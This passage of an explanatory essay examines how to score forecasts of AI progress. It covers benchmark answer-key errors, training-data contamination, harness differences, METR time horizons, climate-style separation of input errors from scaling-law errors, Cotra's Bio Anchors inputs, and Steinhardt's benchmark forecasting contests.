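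FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the June 2026 update corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12 (42% in total). In Tier 4, the hardest part, it corrected or removed 19 of 50. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. A forecast that one model would beat another would therefore probably be judged the same way on both versions, but a forecast of a particular score might not. If the 19 problems could not be answered correctly, no model could have scored above 62% on the old Tier 4. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4.

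Before it announced the errors in FrontierMath, Epoch AI had found that models had solved only 57% of the problems across all their runs. It guessed that with repeated attempts by all those models, the share solved would level off below 70%. The June update left 58% of the problems unchanged. The 57% and 58% figures may be close by coincidence, since a model's answer can sometimes match a wrong answer key. But errors in the benchmark probably explain some of the apparent limit on what the models could solve.

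Smaller changes can also alter a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several that came before the big correction. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens per problem because they were increasingly running out. In January 2026, it fixed two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores. Tier 4 had only 48 private problems, so each was worth about two points, and the two fixes together could have made a forecast that missed by three points in December correct in January without a new model.

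### Leaked answers and practice

By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, above the apparent ceiling of 84%, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had called faulty. Later models may have become better at guessing what a project's maintainers would want. The answers may also have been in their training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had information about the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software.

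To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 test GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out memorized text. On some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem description word for word. OpenAI was not a neutral judge, since a rival's model held the record of 80.9%, but it published evidence against its own model too. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

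Contamination raises scores, so it favours forecasts of progress. It also tends to make the trend too steep, because newer models have had more chances to train on the solutions and discussion of them. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty tests bias scores in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger. Suppose a model solves 405 problems, or 81%. If all 405 are sound, it has solved 97% of the sound problems, but if 31 are faulty ones it passed from memory, it has solved 89%.

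Models can also gain from practice without seeing any of the test questions. A developer who expects people to judge a model by a multiple-choice exam can train it on thousands of other multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this training on the test task and argue that it confounds both comparisons between models and claims of emergence. The practice is legitimate and may really make the model better at such exams. But if an older model knows the same facts and loses ten points because it handles the format badly, a scorer who compares the two will credit those ten points to scale or better algorithms. Giving both models the same practice before the test would remove that advantage, but only if the older model is still available for training.

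### How the best score at a given compute has moved

If practice and better training keep raising scores, a curve that predicts scores from compute should become outdated. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tests this with about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones, mostly from open models. For each benchmark, the researchers estimated the score that only 2% of models with a given pretraining compute exceed. This boundary approximates the best score a developer could expect after post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason. The researchers fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next.

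On four of the six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard competition problems, the boundary kept rising, mainly at the high-compute end. Forecasts based on the old boundary would have been about right on those four benchmarks and too pessimistic about mathematics.

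The stability test is fairly lenient. The share of models above the boundary could double from 2% to 4% and still count as stable. Most periods also lasted only three months, so a slow drift could add up over the years a typical forecast covers.

The same researchers looked for leaks in AIME 2025, a mathematics exam held in February 2025. They used scores on MATH-500, an older test, to predict scores on AIME. If answers had leaked, models released after the exam should have beaten that prediction. In a sample of 90 results, those models beat it slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$), so a modest leak remains possible.

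### One model, two harnesses

The harness, the software that runs a model through a test, controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. This can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

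OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the likely cause two months earlier, based on tests of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter harness makes the same two changes.

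GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. Across reasoning settings, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the Standard harness and at least 96.7% on the other. A forecast that some model would reach 80% by September 2026 would therefore have been wrong if judged on the Standard harness, but right if judged on the other.

If a forecast was about what deployed systems can do, a harness that withholds memory will understate progress. A harness built around a particular model's features will overstate it if older models had no such help. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The gain on that harness was about 55 points, and the other 37 came from switching harnesses. ARC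 Prize now reports both scores and says the Standard harness gives a like-for-like comparison between models from different developers.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no maximum score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR gives the model software tasks of many lengths and fits

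$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%.

The horizon has no upper limit, but METR can run out of long tasks. In January, METR (2026) released an enlarged set of 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Above 16 hours, the measure can still show that a model is very capable, but not whether a forecast of 20 hours was closer than one of 40.

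A benchmark's past values also change. The January update cut the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. A forecast that GPT-5 would reach a three-hour horizon became correct only after this update. The update also shortened the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

In March, METR (2026) corrected a fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours, the value Aigazine reported in February, to 12 hours. Using other reasonable curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning tasks on which it did very well.

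A model's fitted horizon can even fall when the model does better. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Errors in the estimated task lengths probably also inflate the horizons of the best models, since the tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated. Most of these problems therefore favour forecasts of fast growth.

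Reductions in the time horizon look less serious when converted into calendar time. If horizons double every 131 days, lowering a horizon by 35% removes about 81 days of progress, and lowering it by 20% removes about 42 days. The choice of tasks creates much more uncertainty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which spans three and a half doublings, or about 15 months. The time horizon can therefore help judge a forecast that extends over several years, but not one that depends on a few months.

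### Possible substitutes

Replacing a forecast's named benchmark with a newer, harder one when the original no longer works can distort the comparison, because designers often build new benchmarks around what current models can't do. Suppose they write 1,000 questions, a model gets half of them right, and they keep the 500 it got wrong. That model now scores 0%. Another model of equal ability would score above zero if it made somewhat different mistakes, so part of the next model's gain would come from the selection. A benchmark built this way makes models look weak when it appears and makes progress look fast soon afterwards.

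A new benchmark can also have faults. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in place of SWE-bench Verified, but later estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Composite indices are meant to stay useful for longer than any single test. Epoch AI explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from the results of models that have taken several of them. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 73% on an easy test, while B and C score 27% and 50% on a hard one. On the logit scale, B is one unit above A, and C is one unit above B. If scores rise equally steeply with capability on both tests, C is two units above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

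Now suppose the maintainers repair the hard test, which raises B's score to 50% and C's to 62%. C is now only half a unit above B, and so 1.5 units above A instead of two. C's index value has fallen even though its score rose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 (medium) 150, so new data on either model can shift the values of all the others. FrontierMath is one of the component benchmarks, so its errors carried over into the index. Anyone forecasting "160 by 2027" needs to state which version of the index they mean.

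A single number also hides differences between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling* still offers some support for using one, because only the largest of the three factors that account for about 95% of the variation in its scores rises clearly with compute. An index is therefore reasonable for judging a forecast of general progress, but a poor choice for a forecast about mathematics.

Loss is the right measure for judging a forecast of loss, but a weak substitute for judging most other forecasts. It doesn't depend on answer keys or harnesses, but developers rarely publish it in a comparable form for recent models, and pretraining loss doesn't capture what post-training adds. According to *Prescriptive Scaling*, post-training adds little on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, but a lot on hard mathematics and on following instructions.

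Real-world outcomes come closest to what people usually want to know, but they take longer to measure and depend on prices, laws and managers' decisions as well as on the models. Tests are also tidier than most jobs, and METR found that agents score substantially lower when their work is assessed as a whole rather than only by automatic checks. A benchmark forecast may therefore come true while a forecast about jobs made from the same curve fails.

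### The same forecast on three yardsticks

Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI compared the two and found dramatic gains in both, but it had deliberately chosen benchmarks that were prominent in each period and on which the earlier model struggled. Choosing tests that way makes large gains likely in both periods. Epoch calls its approach naive and acknowledges that the comparison is subjective.

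Keeping the same benchmark throughout has the opposite problem. The table uses the MMLU scores for GPT-3 and GPT-4 from the previous section. It replaces GPT-5's score with Epoch's figure for o3, an OpenAI model released a few months before GPT-5.

| Yardstick | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Was the second gain smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.5 points | 6.6 points (o3) | Yes |
| Time horizon, original tasks | 36-fold | 25-fold | Yes |
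| Time horizon, January 2026 tasks | about 23-fold | about 61-fold | No |

MMLU cannot test the forecast, because GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% on it. Later models could gain at most 13.6 points, so the forecast could not have failed on this benchmark.

The two time-horizon verdicts differ because the January update lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's. METR didn't test GPT-3 again, so the 23-fold figure combines GPT-3's old value with GPT-4's new one. The March correction came later, but a 20% cut to GPT-5's horizon would still leave a gain of nearly 50-fold. On a fair reading, none of the three comparisons reliably supports the forecast, although it would have looked correct on the original time horizons alone.

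The verdict on a forecast about small models can also depend on the benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling* estimates that the best score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 over the period of its data, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A forecast that such models would remain below 60% on hard tests would have been badly wrong on MATH Lvl 5 but right on MMLU-Pro. A scorer can't choose between these verdicts unless the forecaster specified which kind of ability they meant.

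### Rules for substitution

Forecasters can prevent most of these disputes by publishing their forecast with rules for replacing the benchmark. If an old forecast has no such rules, the scorer can still publish some before looking up the results.

1. Name the version, the harness and the limits on tokens and attempts. If the maintainers later correct the questions, report the verdict on both versions and treat the corrected one as the main result, unless the forecast was explicitly about the old scores.
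2. Say what will retire the benchmark. The conditions might be that the best score comes within five points of the highest score possible without the faulty questions, or that an independent audit finds errors in more than a tenth of the questions. A threshold that a model reached before then still counts, unless the audit casts doubt on that result.
3. List the substitutes in order of preference, and exclude any whose designers selected questions by testing them on one of the models being compared.
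4. Convert the forecast using models that have taken both tests, as *Prescriptive Scaling* did with MATH-500 and AIME. If the logit of the new score is usually 1.5 lower than that of the old one, a forecast of 90% on the old test becomes 67% on the new. Require a minimum number of shared models, such as ten, with scores away from the floor and ceiling on both tests.
5. Use the same harness for the earlier and later models. When a newer harness suits the later model better, rerun the earlier model on it or report the two results separately.
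6. For a composite index or a time horizon, save the data and code on the day of the forecast. Score later models with the saved version and again with the current one, re-estimating the earlier models as well as the new ones.
7. If no substitute meets the conditions, record the forecast as untested.

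## When a forecast misses, was the scaling law wrong or its assumptions about inputs?

A dated forecast combines a scaling law with a guess about how much compute developers will use by that date. When the forecast misses, either part may be wrong. Climate scientists have the same problem, because a projection for a particular year combines a model of how much the planet warms for a given amount of greenhouse gas with a guess about emissions. They have published a method for telling the two errors apart.

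### Climate projections, scored twice

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared climate models from 1970 to 2007 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017. Its main count covered 17 projections and excluded the one from 2007, because ten years was too short to judge it well. For warming over time, 10 of the 17 were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

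The second measure is warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. The researchers express the result as an implied transient climate response (TCR):

$$\text{TCR}_{\text{implied}} = F_{2\times}\,\frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here $\Delta T/\Delta F$ is the slope of a line through temperature plotted against human-made forcing, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square meter. Suppose a model projected 1.0 °C of warming from 2 watts per square meter of forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.5 °C with 1 watt per square meter. The model projected twice the warming that occurred, but the model and the world both have an implied TCR of 1.85 °C, so the error came entirely from the projected emissions.

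On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent. The best-known case is James Hansen's from 1988. His middle scenario, B, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty.

Scoring a forecast both with and without the correction can show that an accurate forecast was lucky, as well as that a miss was unlucky. Although the count rose from 10 to 14 with the correction, the average skill score was 0.69 on both measures. Hansen's Scenario B rose from 0.48 to 0.79, while a 1970 projection by Mitchell fell from 0.91 to 0.41. Mitchell had predicted the temperature very well by combining a climate that was too sensitive with forcing that was too low, so the two errors offset each other.

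### Doubts about the correction

The correction requires knowing the real forcing, which nobody knows exactly. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers, writes in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that it isn't obvious how to make it. Different kinds of forcing warm the planet by different amounts, and the effect of aerosols (fine airborne particles) is especially uncertain. The method also breaks down when forcing changes abruptly. Hansen's Scenario C assumed almost no growth in forcing after 2000. It fails on the second measure, although scenarios A and B, from the same model, pass.

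The economist Ross McKitrick objects to the statistics. In his tests, temperature fluctuated around a trend while forcing drifted, so regressing one on the other can give a slope that looks precise but means little. When he repeated the analysis with year-to-year changes, the models still didn't differ significantly from observations, but the interval for the observed TCR widened to include negative and implausibly high values. He concludes that the records are too short to test the models' sensitivity, and suspects that some models were right for the wrong reason. A reader replied that his alternative makes no physical sense because it treats temperature as a random walk, and McKitrick concedes that it discards a lot of information.

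Even if McKitrick's version is too pessimistic, he has a point about the count of 14. A projection passes when its difference from observations could be zero, so more projections pass when the measurements are less precise. The same would happen with AI forecasts if scorers knew training compute only to within a factor of ten.

### The same two scores for an AI forecast

For AI, training compute takes the place of forcing. The scorer first compares the forecast with the result on the target date, which gives the calendar score. The scorer then puts the compute that developers actually used into the forecaster's formula and compares the new prediction with the same result, which gives the conditional score.

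Suppose a law gives 12 points on a benchmark for every tenfold increase in compute. The forecaster assumes that compute will grow 100-fold by the target date and predicts a rise of 24 points. Compute grows only 30-fold, and the score rises by 20. On the calendar score, the forecast missed by 4 points. But for 30-fold growth the law gives

$$12 \times \log_{10} 30 = 17.7 \text{ points}$$

so the forecaster lost 6.3 points by expecting too much compute, and the models gained 2.3 points more than the law predicted. The input error was larger than the whole miss.

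The closest equivalent to implied TCR here is the gain per tenfold increase in compute, which was 13.5 points instead of the forecast 12. This shortcut works only if each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If the score follows an S-curve, the scorer has to rerun the original formula with the actual compute. The split between the compute error and the scaling-law error also depends slightly on which one the scorer corrects first. At the observed rate, the missing compute lowered the score by 7.1 points and the steeper law raised it by 3.1, so the net shortfall is still 4 points.

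Whether the input error should count against the forecaster depends on the question being asked. Hausfather and colleagues say that nobody can expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on human behaviour, technology and economic growth. Roger Pielke Jr., a critic of Hansen's projections, agreed about emissions in a comment under Gavin Schmidt's post, but still wrote that the forecasts "ran hot". Both views are reasonable. In the made-up example, a laboratory that wants to know what a 30-fold larger training run will achieve can ignore the 6.3 points, but a government that planned for a particular year can't.

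### "Bio Anchors"

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, usually called "Bio Anchors", estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra split the question in two, so we can score each part of the forecast separately.

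One half of Cotra's forecast is how much compute the training would take with 2020 algorithms. Cotra estimated this by weighting six comparisons with biology, called "anchors". The lowest, based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, has a median of about $10^{28}$ FLOP. The highest, based on all the computation in nervous systems over evolution, has a median of about $10^{41}$ FLOP. Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to an anchor centred on about $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP.

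The other half is how quickly that compute becomes affordable. Cotra assumed that its price would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years. She expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. Together these gave transformative AI an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

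The anchors serve as the scaling law here because they relate the amount of compute to the capability it produces. They can't be tested until someone builds transformative AI, but the forecast's inputs can already be checked. Scott Alexander did so in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year when Epoch AI's figures show about 200% (a threefold gain). Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap, and longer training runs, which Cotra had left out, account for part of the rest.

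Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithms. Her main source found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She lowered the rate to 30% because progress on a narrow, well-defined benchmark seemed easier than progress towards transformative AI. Without that adjustment, her estimate would still have been far too low, at 68% rather than 200%.

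A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. GPT-3 used about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the most heavily weighted anchor requires $10^{11}$ times as much effective compute.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold (Cotra's rates for the years after 2025) | 29 | 2049 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for the forecast) | 20 | 2040 |
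| 10.7-fold (Alexander's figure for what happened) | 11 | 2031 |

The two rows for the forecast probably differ because Cotra expected spending to grow fastest before 2025. Her model also has caps and a range of anchors, so the dates are only illustrations. But they show that an error in a yearly rate, compounded over 11 orders of magnitude, can move the date by decades.

### Disagreement about the inputs

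Alexander took his figures from John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model. *Takeoff speeds update*, which appears to be that report card, gives different figures. It puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, against 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Physical compute grew four- to fivefold a year, while Davidson's settings imply that he expected it only to about double. On these figures, algorithms account for only a little over half of the gap between forecast and actual growth in effective compute, so the forecast for physical compute was also seriously wrong.

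Alexander also says that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, the new growth rates alone move full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034, so wrong inputs explain about half of the shift. The rest comes from cutting the compute that full automation requires from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP, based on a judgment that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. This cut changes the law, and *Takeoff speeds update* calls it the more debatable of the two changes.

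How well Cotra forecast spending depends on whether one checks its growth or its level. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Epoch AI's 2023 estimate for the most expensive training run was less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra expected by 2025. By 2022, Cotra had become more doubtful about a $1 billion run. If spending grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate given in *Takeoff speeds update*, a tenfold gap closes in about two and a half years, so her forecast may have been only slightly early.

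Hadshar also compares Cotra with a group of superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 they expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost had already passed that by 2023. They did better than Cotra on algorithms. They expected the compute needed for image classification to halve every 1.6 years, while Epoch AI's estimate from historical data was every 0.75 years. This comparison is loose because Cotra was forecasting progress towards something much broader than image classification.

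Alexander calls Cotra's median of about 2050 twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. He can show that one input, algorithmic progress, was far off and that the model was sensitive to it. He quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had criticised the model for treating such inputs as single values instead of distributions. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200% a year would have given early dates more weight.

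### When an input forecast has inputs of its own

Compute depends on chip design, prices and budgets, so a forecast of compute can be right for the wrong reasons. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reviews its author's late 2021 post, "Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress", which argued that AI compute had a lot of room to grow.

The post argued in part that transistors would keep shrinking, but transistor density has fallen below its trend. The chipmaker TSMC's 2023 generation improved density by only about 35%, and a later revision had on-chip memory cells no smaller than those of the previous generation. One target in an industry roadmap has slipped from 2028 to 2033. The author says they should have seen the memory problem coming.

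AI chips sped up so quickly, partly through specialisation, that the author can no longer tell whether performance followed transistor density as claimed. The author writes only "Yeah" in reviewing another claim, that funding could grow and buy far more compute than people were used to.

The 2021 post was a success if scored only on the growth of compute, but the reason for that growth matters for the next forecast. If higher spending and specialised chips caused most of it, growth may end when budgets stop rising and designers run out of ways to specialise. The author graded their own post, and found several claims too speculative or too hard to measure to grade.

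### How well can anyone measure the inputs?

Developers of leading models rarely disclose training compute. Epoch AI lists Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its dataset with an estimated training compute above $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the dataset covers only models whose compute it can estimate. In the example with 12 points per tenfold increase, suppose the scorer's figure of 30-fold growth could be off by a factor of two either way:

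| Actual growth in compute | Law's prediction | Lost to inputs | Gained over the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 14.1 points | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 30-fold | 17.7 points | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 21.3 points | 2.7 | −1.3 |

A factor of two is a modest error for an outside estimate of a model's inputs, but it can change whether the models appear to have done better or worse than the law predicted. The calendar score avoids this problem because it depends only on the date and the result.

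Better algorithms have the same effect in the table as more compute. If compute grew 30-fold and algorithms became twice as efficient, effective compute grew 60-fold and the models fell short of the law. So the scorer also needs a figure for algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ enormously. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates with error bars that run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16- to 60-fold a year. One reader objected that this result depends largely on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used a great deal of compute for what they could do.

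At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that improvements to the core training algorithm since 2018 add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. Cotra assumed the same rate. But the figure leaves out the Transformer itself (the network design behind today's language models), the Chinchilla correction and better training data. Cotra needed a figure for everything that reduces the compute required, so the low estimate doesn't vindicate her forecast. It does suggest that much of what she missed is poorly described as "algorithms".

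Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after $73 of training, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. The post, whose author claims no expertise in training language models, suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently and 8 from better data. These factors multiply to 600, but other combinations would too.

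Some efficiency gains depend on both the algorithm and the amount of compute. In an experiment Epoch AI describes, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, with $10^{15}$ FLOP of training, and 26 times as efficient with $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. If developers had adopted the Transformer and then only built larger models, the usual methods would have shown steady algorithmic progress in years when nobody improved the algorithm. A forecaster who multiplies separate growth rates for compute and algorithms misses this interaction, and would be too optimistic about algorithms if compute stopped growing. The experiment was small, though, and applying its results to modern models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude.

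### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

The newest gains make it hardest to tell whether a forecast missed because of the scaling law or its assumptions about inputs. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Since 2024, developers have used it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models use compute for the extra training and for every answer, and the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 covered neither use.

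GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and very large model, though OpenAI has published neither figure. For a pair like this, the conditional score breaks down much as it did for Hansen's Scenario C. If compute halves while the score rises by 5 points, the gain per tenfold increase in compute is minus 17 points. The result is negative because the formula leaves out whatever caused the improvement, not because more compute makes models worse.

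Epoch AI wrote in January 2026 that leading benchmarks showed capabilities accelerating, "propped up" by reasoning models. Do such gains mean that people who forecast improvement from scale were right?

There is a good case that the gains from reasoning models fit forecasts based on compute. Reinforcement learning and long answers consume compute, and companies that had bet on compute were able to use them. Before reasoning models appeared, Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy had also defined effective compute to include all forms of algorithmic progress. Alexander argues that the scaling laws have "mostly held". He accepts that computing longer per answer put a kink in the trend of METR's time horizons around 2024, but he doesn't regard it as the kind of new paradigm that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Cotra's critics, had expected to upset her calculations.

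However, $C$ in the older formulas stands for the compute of a training run on text. A law with reinforcement learning or answer length on its axis is a new law with new constants, and it needs its own test. Finnveden also changed his axis when he moved from the Kaplan law to the Chinchilla one, but both versions described the same kind of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* lists reasoning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency gains. Epoch AI says that existing estimates of progress don't fully capture improvements made after the initial training, because developers publish too little about the compute involved.

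The more serious difficulty is circularity. Suppose a new model has the same initial training as its predecessor, plus reinforcement learning that adds 20% to the training compute, and it writes answers ten times as long. Its score rises by 15 points. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, the law predicts a rise of only 1 point from the extra training. A defender could say that 15 points correspond to an 18-fold increase in effective compute, so the law was right and the new methods supplied the effective compute that the extra training didn't. But the defender calculated the 18-fold figure from the score itself, and any score, even a lower one, can be made to fit the law that way.

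Effective compute can test a scaling law only if the gain from better methods is estimated from separate evidence, such as an experiment that trains models with old and new recipes on equal compute and compares them on tasks outside the forecast. For reasoning models, a developer could also compare the same model's results with short and long answers, and before and after reinforcement learning. The reasoning setting can have a large effect, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show.

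Without measurements like these, we have to judge the old forecast by its wording, as people would have understood it before anyone knew about reasoning models. "AI will keep improving as companies spend more on compute" covers the new methods, but a curve that predicts scores from initial training compute doesn't. The curve's author therefore can't count the 14 extra points in the example as a success, and if the curve was conditional on the old recipe, a critic can't count them as a failure. Pimpale and colleagues made this easy by saying that their simple-scaffold forecast excluded extra computation on reasoning. Cotra's 2020 report didn't mention reasoning models, but it estimated when transformative AI would become affordable through any combination of cheaper compute, larger budgets and better algorithms. Gains from reinforcement learning therefore count towards her inputs, and they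 make her estimate of algorithmic progress look even lower.

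## How have expert forecasts and predictions of a slowdown fared?

Forecasts of AI progress based on judgment rather than fitted curves have mostly been too low for hard benchmarks, though some recent ones came close. The best-known forecast of very fast progress has so far proved too fast. Claims of a plateau are harder to score because the most famous one can be interpreted in several ways.

### Steinhardt's contests

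In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters according to a proper scoring rule. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems released by Steinhardt's group. At the time, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH.

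Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected the best models to score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. The models scored 50.3% and 68%, both far into the tails of the forecast distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on a video-recognition benchmark, but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately altered pictures.

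The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google model announced on the day the forecast fell due. A day earlier, the record was about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. But the timing of the announcement doesn't fully explain the error, because the forecasters had not expected scores above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt says he found even their 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution a forecaster could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his MMLU interval would have contained the result. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a forecast with no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their distribution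 for 2026.

A scaling curve might not have helped. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, quotes the paper that introduced MATH, which reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size. The paper argued that if this trend continued, substantial progress would require better algorithms as well as scale. Minerva's developers did use more than scale, including extra training on mathematical text and a majority vote over many attempted answers. Minerva's results were therefore consistent with the paper's conditional claim, but anyone who read that claim as a forecast of slow progress was wrong within 18 months.

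One reader of Steinhardt's post suggested a different baseline, the usual rate of improvement on a benchmark soon after its release. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The reader acknowledged that he was suggesting this with hindsight.

In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The results, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his distributions. Hypermind's forecasters were again much too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% in July 2022. The straight-line forecast in *GPT-4 Predictions* was about 79%, an error about half as large, but it was made seven months later with more information.

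Steinhardt also checked his reasoning and found that he had identified most of the sources of improvement on MATH, but had forgotten that developers would train larger models on more text. Two good results are too few to establish that he is well calibrated, but they show that a forecaster could learn from the first round.

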